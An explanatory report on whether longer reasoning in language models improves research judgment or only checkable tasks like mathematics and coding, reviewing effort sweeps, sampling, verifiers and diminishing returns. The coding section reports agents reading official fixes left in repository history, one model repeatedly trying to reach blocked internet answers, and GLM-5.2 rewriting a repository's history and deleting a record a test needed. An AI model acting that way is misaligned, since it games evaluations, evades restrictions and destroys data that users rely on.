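# Whether longer reasoning improves research judgment or only problem solving with checkable answers

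## What do "longer reasoning", "research judgment" and "checkable answer" mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Most leading AI models now do this, and they usually solve harder mathematics and programming problems when they can write more. Those problems have checkable answers, which a program or an answer key can mark right or wrong. Much of scientific research depends on decisions that can't be checked this way when they are made, such as which idea deserves a month of work, which experiment would test it and what a muddled result means. Experiments are needed to find out whether longer reasoning improves those decisions or only helps models solve problems with checkable answers.

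Research judgment matters most for AI systems that do AI research. Testing an idea about AI usually means training or running a model on expensive chips, so experimental compute (the computation used to run experiments, as opposed to thinking about them) limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) treat judgment as a multiplier on this compute, so a researcher with twice the skill reaches the same score with half as much. More hardware may do little for a system that picks poor experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the coding agent Codex repeated eight research tasks on eight H100 processors instead of slower A6000s, and its papers' score in automated review fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes the drop to the agent's experiment design. The difference could be noise, since the test used one agent and three trials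 per task, but there was no sign of a gain. If longer reasoning did improve judgment, a laboratory could make progress by spending money on tokens, which are comparatively cheap, instead of chip-hours.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation (Hallie 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes through the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The model generates reasoning tokens, the text it writes for itself before answering, in the same way. They help because an intermediate result, once written down, becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

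Models learn to use this room through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed account. Its researchers gave an existing language model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the required format. They put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the rule for correctness in its simplest form: 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm graded each attempt against its siblings:

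advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. A question provides no training signal if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail.

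The model's responses grew longer during training without any instruction to reason at length. They included more rechecking and more alternative approaches, while accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For general requests, which no program could mark, DeepSeek-AI used reward models, networks that learn from examples which replies people would prefer. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. In this model at least, long reasoning developed almost entirely through training on checkable tasks.

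Users now control the amount of reasoning through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from none to max and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem. The customer pays for these tokens but cannot read them.

### Three ways to spend inference compute

Inference compute is all the computation used to run a trained model on a task. It can go toward a longer chain of thought, several parallel attempts, or more steps with tools, and these have different effects.

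A longer chain of thought carries one line of reasoning further. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to force this. Researchers block the marker that would end the model's thinking, and may add the word "Wait", so that the model continues and often rechecks what it has written. However, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that starts from a misconception can recover only by correcting itself along the same path.

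Parallel attempts each start afresh, and a selection step then chooses among them. For short numerical answers, a majority vote is enough; voting over 16 attempts raised the score of DeepSeek-AI's model on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. The chance of success is the probability that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the probability that the selection step picks a right one if there is one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the selection method can matter. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems. When the same model read the three and chose one, 376 of 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions from the same candidates. Most of the gap arose because the judging models sometimes failed to return a usable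 choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions, which still left running the code ahead by 16. Neither voting nor running code can select among rival research proposals, because they have no majority answer to count and no examples to run.

Some methods search over partial answers, branching midway and dropping weak branches. Hariri and colleagues treat this as a separate regime. It also needs a selector, which must be able to score unfinished answers.

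More steps with tools let a model run code, open a file or click through a website. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared taking more steps with thinking longer, using a web-browsing agent built on Google's small Gemma 3 12B model. Prompting the agent to check again after it had declared itself finished raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using an equivalent amount of compute for longer thinking before each action, or for a vote among candidate actions, gained less than 3%. The size of the difference is uncertain, because five points is about three of the 62 test tasks. Their explanation is more convincing than the exact figures: a further step brings in information from outside, while further thinking rearranges what the agent already has.

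Web search, one of the most common tools, makes reasoning harder to measure because a model can look up information instead of reasoning for longer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on medical questions with and without search. Search raised its accuracy on MedXpertQA, a hard set of exam questions, from 28.5% to 40.6%. On the older MedMCQA set, the agent found pages containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it almost always got those questions right. Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, which is only part of the gain from search. The rest came from ordinary reading, which is useful but isn't the same as longer reasoning. Leaks are a greater risk in tests of research judgment, because a model asked which of two published ideas worked better can find the papers.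 Testers can avoid this by turning search off or using unpublished results.

### Four skills of research judgment

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, means deciding which ideas to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn include the same three parts in their definition and treat predicting an experiment's result as a supporting ability. This report counts prediction as a fourth skill because it is the easiest to score. The four skills differ a good deal in how soon anyone learns whether a judgment was right.

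| Skill | Example | What settles it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| For comparison: a checkable task | Write a program that sorts a list | A test suite, in seconds |
| Foreseeing outcomes | Will a higher learning rate lower this small model's error? | The experiment itself, in minutes to weeks |
| Designing experiments | Which comparison would show that cleaner data, and not simply more data, caused an improvement? | Partly the result, in days; a flaw may surface only when someone tries to repeat the work |
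| Choosing ideas | Which of two research directions deserves the next year? | Later work, after years; often nobody tries the rejected direction |
| Interpreting results | Two experiments point in opposite directions. Does the theory survive? | Sometimes a further experiment; otherwise experts go on disagreeing |

The placings are rough, because some uses of each skill are easier to check than others. Interpretation includes deciding whether a small gain is real or just luck, which a few repeat runs will usually settle. A choice between two ideas is quick to check if each takes an afternoon to try.

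A checkable task is one whose answer a program, a proof checker or an answer key can mark right or wrong quickly and with little effort. A verifier is anything that separates good answers from bad, including trained scoring models and human judges, though these only estimate quality and can be wrong in systematic ways. It matters whether a verifier is available while the model works or only for training and grading. Competition mathematics has an answer key for training and grading, but the model can't use it while solving the problem. A programming problem with public examples also lets the model test its code as it works. The result of an experiment that has already been run can grade a model's forecast, and could serve as a training signal, but the model can't use it while making the forecast. Choosing a research direction seldom has a verifier at any stage, unless one counts expert opinion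 or, years later, a measure such as citations.

### What an effort sweep can answer

Discussions of longer reasoning tend to conflate four questions: whether more reasoning helps a fixed model on research tasks, whether it helps as much as it does in mathematics, whether it can replace a better model, and whether it can replace experiments. To separate them, let G(m, b, e) be the average score of model m on a given set of research tasks, with reasoning budget b and experimental compute e. Hariri and colleagues define a similar curve over the budget alone, and note that it isn't guaranteed to rise.

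To test whether more effort helps a fixed model, we change b and hold m and e constant. An effort sweep does this by running one model on the same tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Because the weights are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the setting. Comparing a newer model with an older one changes m, and usually b as well. The newer model may have read more papers, trained on better examples or learned a different style of reasoning, and Hariri and colleagues warn that such differences arrive all at once. If the newer model picks better experiments, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn's study contains both designs. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, nearly always at each model's highest reasoning setting, which tracks progress across models. They also ran a single model, Anthropic's Opus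 5.0, at low, medium and max effort, and these are the runs that bear on longer reasoning.

To compare how much longer reasoning helps with research judgment and with mathematics, researchers need to vary reasoning effort on both kinds of task. They also need to account for the starting scores, because a model that already scores 95% at low effort can gain at most five percentage points. Yang and colleagues add that the type of task, its difficulty and the available feedback all change together from one field to another, so a gap between two fields does not show which of these caused it. A smaller gain on research questions than on mathematics would be consistent with the idea that checkability matters, but would not prove it.

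The trade against a better model is about whether a weaker model with a large b can match a stronger one with a small b. Yang and colleagues' results show that this comparison can give a different answer from a sweep. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, scored 76.7% with one answer and 86.7% when it wrote three and chose among them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% with one answer, at about 10 cents a problem against 18 for Flash with the extra inference. Flash improved but was still less accurate and more expensive than Opus 5.5. In programming, Flash beat Opus 5.5 with a single answer, 99% to 93%. Hallie writes that on hard multi-step work, larger models finish tasks that smaller ones cannot finish at any effort. That is a vendor's report of its own testing, and the accompanying curves are illustrations, not data.

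Replacing experiments, the most ambitious of the four, means raising b and reducing e without lowering the score. Thinking can replace an experiment only to the extent that the result already follows from what the model knows. A model can work out in advance that a training run will exceed a chip's memory, but it may have no way to tell whether a new mixture of training data will lower the error by 1%. A direct test fixes a target score and measures how much experimental compute the model needs to reach it at each level of effort. Jaffe and Sherburn's set-up suits this test because its budget of 40 hours on one H100 processor counts only the time the chip is busy. Thinking uses none of that budget, though it costs money and counts towards a separate limit of 120 hours of clock time.

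Even a proper sweep of effort settings needs careful reading, because the settings control more than reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, which affect every token the model produces, including its tool calls. A model makes fewer tool calls at low effort, and Hallie reports that at high effort it reads more files and verifies more of its work. When tools are on, a sweep therefore mixes longer reasoning with more looking up and more checking. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking. Anthropic notes that this happens between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns users of its testing software that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling, so they may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy, even at high effort. "Which of these two ideas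 is more promising?" could well look easy. If the score stays flat across a sweep, the extra reasoning may not have helped, or there may have been no extra reasoning, and only a count of the reasoning tokens at each level can distinguish the two.

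## How much does longer reasoning help when the answer can be checked?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME problems against the compute it used while answering. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy climbs fairly steadily across it. A straight line on a chart like this means that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points:

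accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(compute)

Here b is the gain in accuracy each time the number of reasoning tokens doubles. If b is 8 points, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 8 points. The next 8 points take another 2,000 tokens, and the 8 after that take another 4,000. This pattern can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, became more accurate on AIME as its responses grew longer during training. Training was also changing the model's weights, so the gain can't be attributed to length alone. A change late in training comes closer to isolating the effect of length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. On a collection of 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens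 and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Extra attempts did little to close the gap, as a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The logarithmic rule also fits well for at least one set of tasks outside competition mathematics. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 180 spatial tasks at four levels of effort. Output grew from about 73,000 tokens per task at low effort to 250,000 at max, and the success rate rose from 35.0% to 50.6%. The gain per doubling of output, calculated from the paper's figures, was about 9 points between low and medium, 10 between medium and high, and 8 between high and max.

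### Effort sweeps in mathematics and coding

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models on several benchmarks, changing the effort setting but keeping the tasks and prompts the same. The mathematics test was 30 problems from AIME 2026, each attempted ten times. The coding tests were 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which an agent carries out through a command line, and 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in which an agent changes a real software project. The table shows the percentage that OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models solved at low and extra-high effort.

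| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 38.6 → 84.1 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 56.8 → 72.7 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 61.4 → 77.3 | 59.1 → 59.1 |

Longer reasoning clearly helps in mathematics. Luna gained 21 points on AIME and sol only 3, but sol had little room to improve. Luna's errors fell by 86% and sol's by 91%. Seven of the eight models scored higher at their top setting than at their lowest reasoning setting, and the eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell one point from 96.3%. Harder problems leave more room for a gain. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on V4 Flash's successor, reports that accuracy on MathArena Apex, a set of especially difficult competition problems, rose from 25.3%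 to 65.6% as effort increased. The same increase in effort added 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems on which the model was already near its ceiling.

The coding results (see the last two columns of the table) need more careful interpretation because the original version of SWE-Bench Pro left each project's history on the machine, and that history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The average gain across all eight models from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest was about 26 points in the original environment and about 8 in the corrected one, where five models improved, one stayed level and two got worse.

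The eight-point estimate may be too low. The benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which penalises high effort, and at extra-high effort sol tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks, even though the restrictions blocked it. With 44 tasks and one run at each setting, a few lucky or unlucky runs would also move the average noticeably. Still, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a similar pattern across several coding agents, in which higher effort always produced more output but was only loosely associated with higher accuracy.

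Agents do more checking at high effort, but this doesn't help if they check the wrong thing. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, all eight models checked more at high effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In one Terminal-Bench task, which involved cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record that the test required.

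### Repeated sampling

Another way to spend compute on a checkable problem is to try it many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time would therefore find a right answer about 96% of the time with 64 attempts, and about 99.9% of the time with 128.

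The 96% is useful only if the correct attempts can be identified. On average, about three of the 64 attempts will be correct. A proof checker or a full set of tests would identify them, but a majority vote would probably miss them, because the same mistake repeated in six or seven attempts would get more votes. For a research proposal, there may be no way to identify the good attempts.

The formula may also explain the logarithmic rule. A problem with success rate p tends to take roughly 1/p attempts to solve. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems with p between 1/8 and 1/16, between 1/16 and 1/32, and so on. Each time the number of attempts doubles, about the same number of additional problems should be solved. Something similar may happen within a long chain of thought, which often contains several attempts at the same problem, although they aren't independent.

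Putting a model's average score into the formula gives misleading results, because success rates differ between problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt. If every problem had that success rate, 64 attempts would be virtually certain to solve all 30. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 64 attempts solved 90.0%, or 27 problems, so the success rate on the other three was zero or very small. A majority vote reached 86.7%, or 26 problems, so on this test voting gave the right answer to all but one of the problems that the attempts had solved.

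Programming contests show how much recognising good answers can help. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more candidate programs than that and chose among them using public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submitting 50 candidates at random. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without selecting among its programs, because the contest's grader could identify the successful ones.

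A checker can also save money. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if an external check failed. On Terminal-Bench, this gave Claude Sonnet 5 a success rate of 83.0%, compared with 76.1% when it always used the highest effort, and cut the cost by 8.7%. Some of the improvement must come from having a second attempt. When the models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

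### Where the returns fall

Even when answers can be checked, more reasoning eventually stops helping. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving 60 AIME problems to two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Each model had to keep reasoning until it reached its budget and then answer.

| Budget (tokens) | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy |
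|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Doubling the reasoning length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised R1-32B's accuracy by 8.7 points, and doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3, which is close to the logarithmic rule. Doubling from 8,000 to 16,000 added only 1.1. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for R1-32B and 1.8 for s1-32B.

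The evidence that accuracy flattens is much stronger than the evidence that it falls. The test has only 60 problems, so each problem is worth 1.7 points and each drop amounts to about one problem at most. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers switched between right and wrong as the token budget grew, and concluded that harmful switches outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens. But from 1,000 tokens upward, those counts imply a net gain of 111 correct answers, which is more than the number of problems on the test and doesn't fit the accuracy figures.

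Examples from Zhou and colleagues make it plausible that a model can abandon a correct answer as it reasons longer. On one counting problem, R1-32B had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had decided that it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 such reversals and attributed 54 to explicit reconsideration of a correct answer. This happened sooner on easy problems. On MATH-500, whose problems are graded by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

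Some of the harm may come from forcing the model to keep reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that a model can get stuck repeating itself if researchers suppress its stopping point too often. Zhou and colleagues found similar accuracy in answers that ran long without forcing, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. Models write more on hard problems, so we would expect those answers to be wrong more often anyway.

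Newer models that control their own reasoning length also reach a plateau. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, at four effort levels on software repair, customer service and general tool use. Compared with no reasoning, low effort improved results slightly and used 1.48 million fewer tokens, because the model wrote far less in its visible replies and tool calls. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to max used a further 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain.

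At that last step, from high to max effort, 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 12% went to tasks that the model failed at high effort but solved at max. An AI judge that looked for removable text classed about two-thirds of the reasoning at max effort as useful work, so much of the extra reasoning was apparently sensible but didn't change the result.

The point at which gains level off depends on the task. On AIME 2026, Sun and colleagues found that Kimi K3 went from 65.7% at low effort to 89.0% at high and 90.7% at max, so nearly all the improvement came by high effort. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the same model scored 52.3% at high and 70.5% at max. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, Kimi K3 gained 10.1 points from low to high and another 5.8 at extra-high. The GPT-6 and Claude models in that test improved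 at every step, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Qwen may have declined because its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is shorter than the other models', and longer reasoning fills it sooner. All 65 runs that exceeded the context window were Qwen's.

### Very large searches

Extra compute can greatly improve written proofs, but the gain depends on judging the proofs correctly. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that scored 21 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. With additional search and self-correction, it scored 35, the gold-medal threshold. A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially took part in the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 points, one above the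 gold cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the system found all the proofs it submitted within about the first 707 million of the 2.31 billion tokens it used. The developers used models to judge the proofs during the search, and they attribute a judging error to a blind spot that such models appear to share.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took a far larger search. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer has checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on another model's assessment.

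## Why might longer reasoning stop helping when nothing can check the answer?

Longer reasoning has improved results in mathematics and coding on tasks that a program, an answer key or a grader could mark. It may help less with research judgment, for three main reasons. Models learned to reason by practising on marked answers, so what they learned may not carry over to questions that can't be marked. A model that thinks of more options still has to pick one, with nothing to check the choice. And thinking can't supply facts that only an experiment would reveal.

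### Training on marked answers

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law". Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei gives a new diet as an example that is hard to verify. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years.

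Forecasting the results of small experiments has most of these properties, while choosing a research direction has almost none, so verifier's law implies that forecasting will be much easier to train.

Karpathy (2025) similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. Models have to learn other skills by imitating examples or through generalisation, where training on one kind of task happens to improve performance on another. Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag.

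This argument extends Wei's and Karpathy's points to effort settings, which neither of them discusses. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits led to correct answers. In mathematics, these include trying a special case, substituting a result back into the equation and starting again after a contradiction. A higher effort setting lets the model use those habits more. But a research question may call for other habits, such as remembering how similar projects failed, and training on graded answers may never have rewarded them. In that case, the extra tokens help only if the mathematical habits transfer to research.

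Extra reasoning could even do harm. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a tiny network that estimates the hidden weights in a linear equation. Training gives the network a rule for correcting its estimate, and each reasoning step applies the rule once more. In a simplified form of their result, the error along one direction of the data changes like this:

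error after k steps = starting error × (1 − t/g)^k

Here t is how much the test problems vary in that direction, and g is roughly how much the training problems did. If t/g is 0.5, every step halves the error. If the test depends on a direction in which the training problems varied little, t/g might be 3, and every step doubles the size of the error. A language model's reasoning is far more complicated than a repeated linear correction, so this example shows how longer reasoning could do harm, but not that it does.

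Marked answers also seem to matter for learning to use a long token budget. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared models that imitate correct worked solutions with models that make their own attempts and learn from marks. They proved that the lead in score of the models trained with marks grows with the square root of the token budget, where the score rewards reaching the answer early as well as reaching it at all. The proof assumes that the number of training examples grows with the budget, and that the starting model's solutions vary widely in length and have a reasonable chance of beating its own average. The lead also grew with the budget when the researchers trained small Llama models on mathematics problems.

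In the title of Setlur and colleagues' paper, "without verification" refers to training. A model whose answers were graded during training might still reason usefully about a question that nobody can grade, and their proof doesn't address that case.

### Choosing among unmarked answers

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 64 attempts will usually include a right answer. But someone who can't check them and picks one at random will still be right only 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

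Most real choices fall somewhere between a blind pick and a perfect check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a judge who accepts some answers, rejects others and submits one of the accepted answers at random. With a very large number of attempts, the chance that the submitted answer is right approaches

pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt, T is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose p is 5% and T is 90%. If the judge accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the limit is 83%. If the judge accepts 20% of them, it falls to 19%. A judge who can't tell the difference accepts 90% of both, which brings us back to 5%.

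Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that when a model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make a majority vote more certain to choose it. Iyengar gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems, using the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one right answer on 98% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on only about 43%.

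Asking more judges may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. On that test, taking a majority vote among repeated judgments could make an accepted answer less likely to be right, because it increased the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right ones. This didn't happen on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

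Hariri and colleagues note that when scores are imperfect, picking the highest-scoring candidate from a larger pool can lead to a worse choice, because the pool is more likely to contain a candidate that the judge overrates. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers. A model that drafts 50 research proposals and submits the one it rates highest may therefore submit the most persuasive proposal instead of the most promising.

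A model that considers several ideas in one long chain of thought can use what it learned from a rejected idea to improve the next, which it can't do across separate attempts. But it still needs some way to tell whether the new idea is better, just as it would need a way to choose among separate attempts.

### Facts that only an experiment can supply

Suppose a model has to forecast whether a new mixture of training data will improve a language model or make no difference, and everything it knows fits both outcomes. It has read the same papers in either case, so apart from random variation it will reason the same way and make the same forecast. That forecast will be wrong in one of the two cases, however long the model thinks.

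Missing information puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each about which of two methods worked better. Published facts settle 60 of them and don't favour either method in the other 40. A perfect reasoner would get all 60 right and guess correctly on about half of the other 40, for a score of about 80%. A model that scores 65% could improve by thinking longer, but going above 80% would take luck or new data.

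The information argument is the hardest of the three to dispute, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling on improvement is. Models often fail to work out what follows from facts they already have, and longer reasoning can help with that. If most forecasting errors are of this kind, the ceiling may be too high to matter.

A model can also reason about something when it should go and check. *Thinking vs. Doing* found that a web agent gained more from taking more steps than from thinking longer, and *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how thinking can stop a model from taking a step at all. In one case, a model reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another, the model formed a guess and wrote a search query to confirm it, whereas without thinking it wrote a neutral query and found the answer.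 These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. An AI researcher would be making the same mistake if it reasoned its way to skipping an easy experiment.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Research ideas aren't simply right or wrong, so it's useful to have a version of the selection argument for judgments of degree. Suppose that a judge thinks about an idea k separate times and averages the k scores. Each score is the idea's true quality plus two errors. One error is the same every time, for example because the judge overrates anything fashionable. The other varies, for example because the judge only sometimes remembers that a similar project failed. If the errors are independent of each other and of the idea's quality, the correlation between the average score and true quality is

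s_q ÷ √(s_q² + s_b² + s_e²/k)

where s_q is the spread of true quality, s_b is the spread of the error common to every train of thought and s_e is the spread of the error that varies. Averaging shrinks s_e²/k but leaves s_b² untouched. If all three spreads equal 1, the correlation rises from 0.58 with one train of thought to 0.70 with 16, and it never passes 0.71.

The table converts the correlation to pairwise accuracy, the chance of picking the better of two ideas, assuming that quality and errors follow bell curves. Quality and the varying error both have a spread of 1, but the spreads in the table are made up for illustration and not measured from any model.

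| Spread of the common error | 1 train of thought | 4 | 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 63% | 64% | 65% | 65% |

More thinking helps a judge a lot when its trains of thought have no error in common, but when they share a large error, the judge does little better than it would after a single train of thought.

Bay and Yearick use a closely related formula from survey statistics to estimate a model's accuracy rather than to choose between answers. If the errors in any two judgments have correlation ρ, then n judgments are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. When the error common to all the judgments is as large as the error that varies between them, ρ is 0.5, so even a thousand judgments are worth less than two independent ones.

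Some writers on AI forums guess, without data, that a model with weak research taste would get steeply diminishing returns from deliberating at great length, though one allows that very fast thinking might make this work. They think a model could learn to choose better experiments by seeing the results of many more of them or by learning more from each one.

A long chain of thought could do better or worse than an average of separate ones. Later thoughts build on earlier ones, so an early mistake may affect everything that follows. But a model might also check whether it rated an idea highly only because the idea is fashionable, which could reduce the error that separate chains share. Averaging can't reduce that error. Much of the disagreement about longer reasoning is about how often models do this kind of checking.

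### Tasks on which deliberation hurts

Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried several of these on the models of the time in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. In one, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of the same problems, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o without reasoning.

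Reasoning also hurt when models had to learn labels for ten vehicles. A simple rule predicted 80% of the labels, but each vehicle also had a unique colour that identified it. GPT-4o needed about 3 passes through the list to learn every label when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to favour the simple rule, even though the correct labels were already in its context.

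These questions all have definite right answers, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning seems to hurt when success depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words. If good research taste depends partly on such patterns, which scientists absorb over years of projects, then longer reasoning could make a model's choices worse by replacing a good hunch with a rule that is easier to state.

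Later tests give this idea some support but don't settle it. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models at working out hidden rules from examples. It compared different models, so the length of the reasoning may not be the cause. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extra thinking helped models see past a literal reading of a social situation, but on some trick questions about physics it led them to abandon a correct first answer.

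Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether longer reasoning reduces biases in decisions, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Seven models answered 30 management questions, with and without a detail designed to bias them, in 12,350 calls. Bias didn't reliably fall as the models used more reasoning tokens. However, the models didn't reason for long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per answer at all three thinking budgets, and even the models that used the most averaged around 1,600. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the tens of thousands of tokens that a model may now use at high effort.

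Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five of the anchoring questions, although with so few questions the result could be chance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, a specific instruction can reduce a common error that longer reasoning does not fix.

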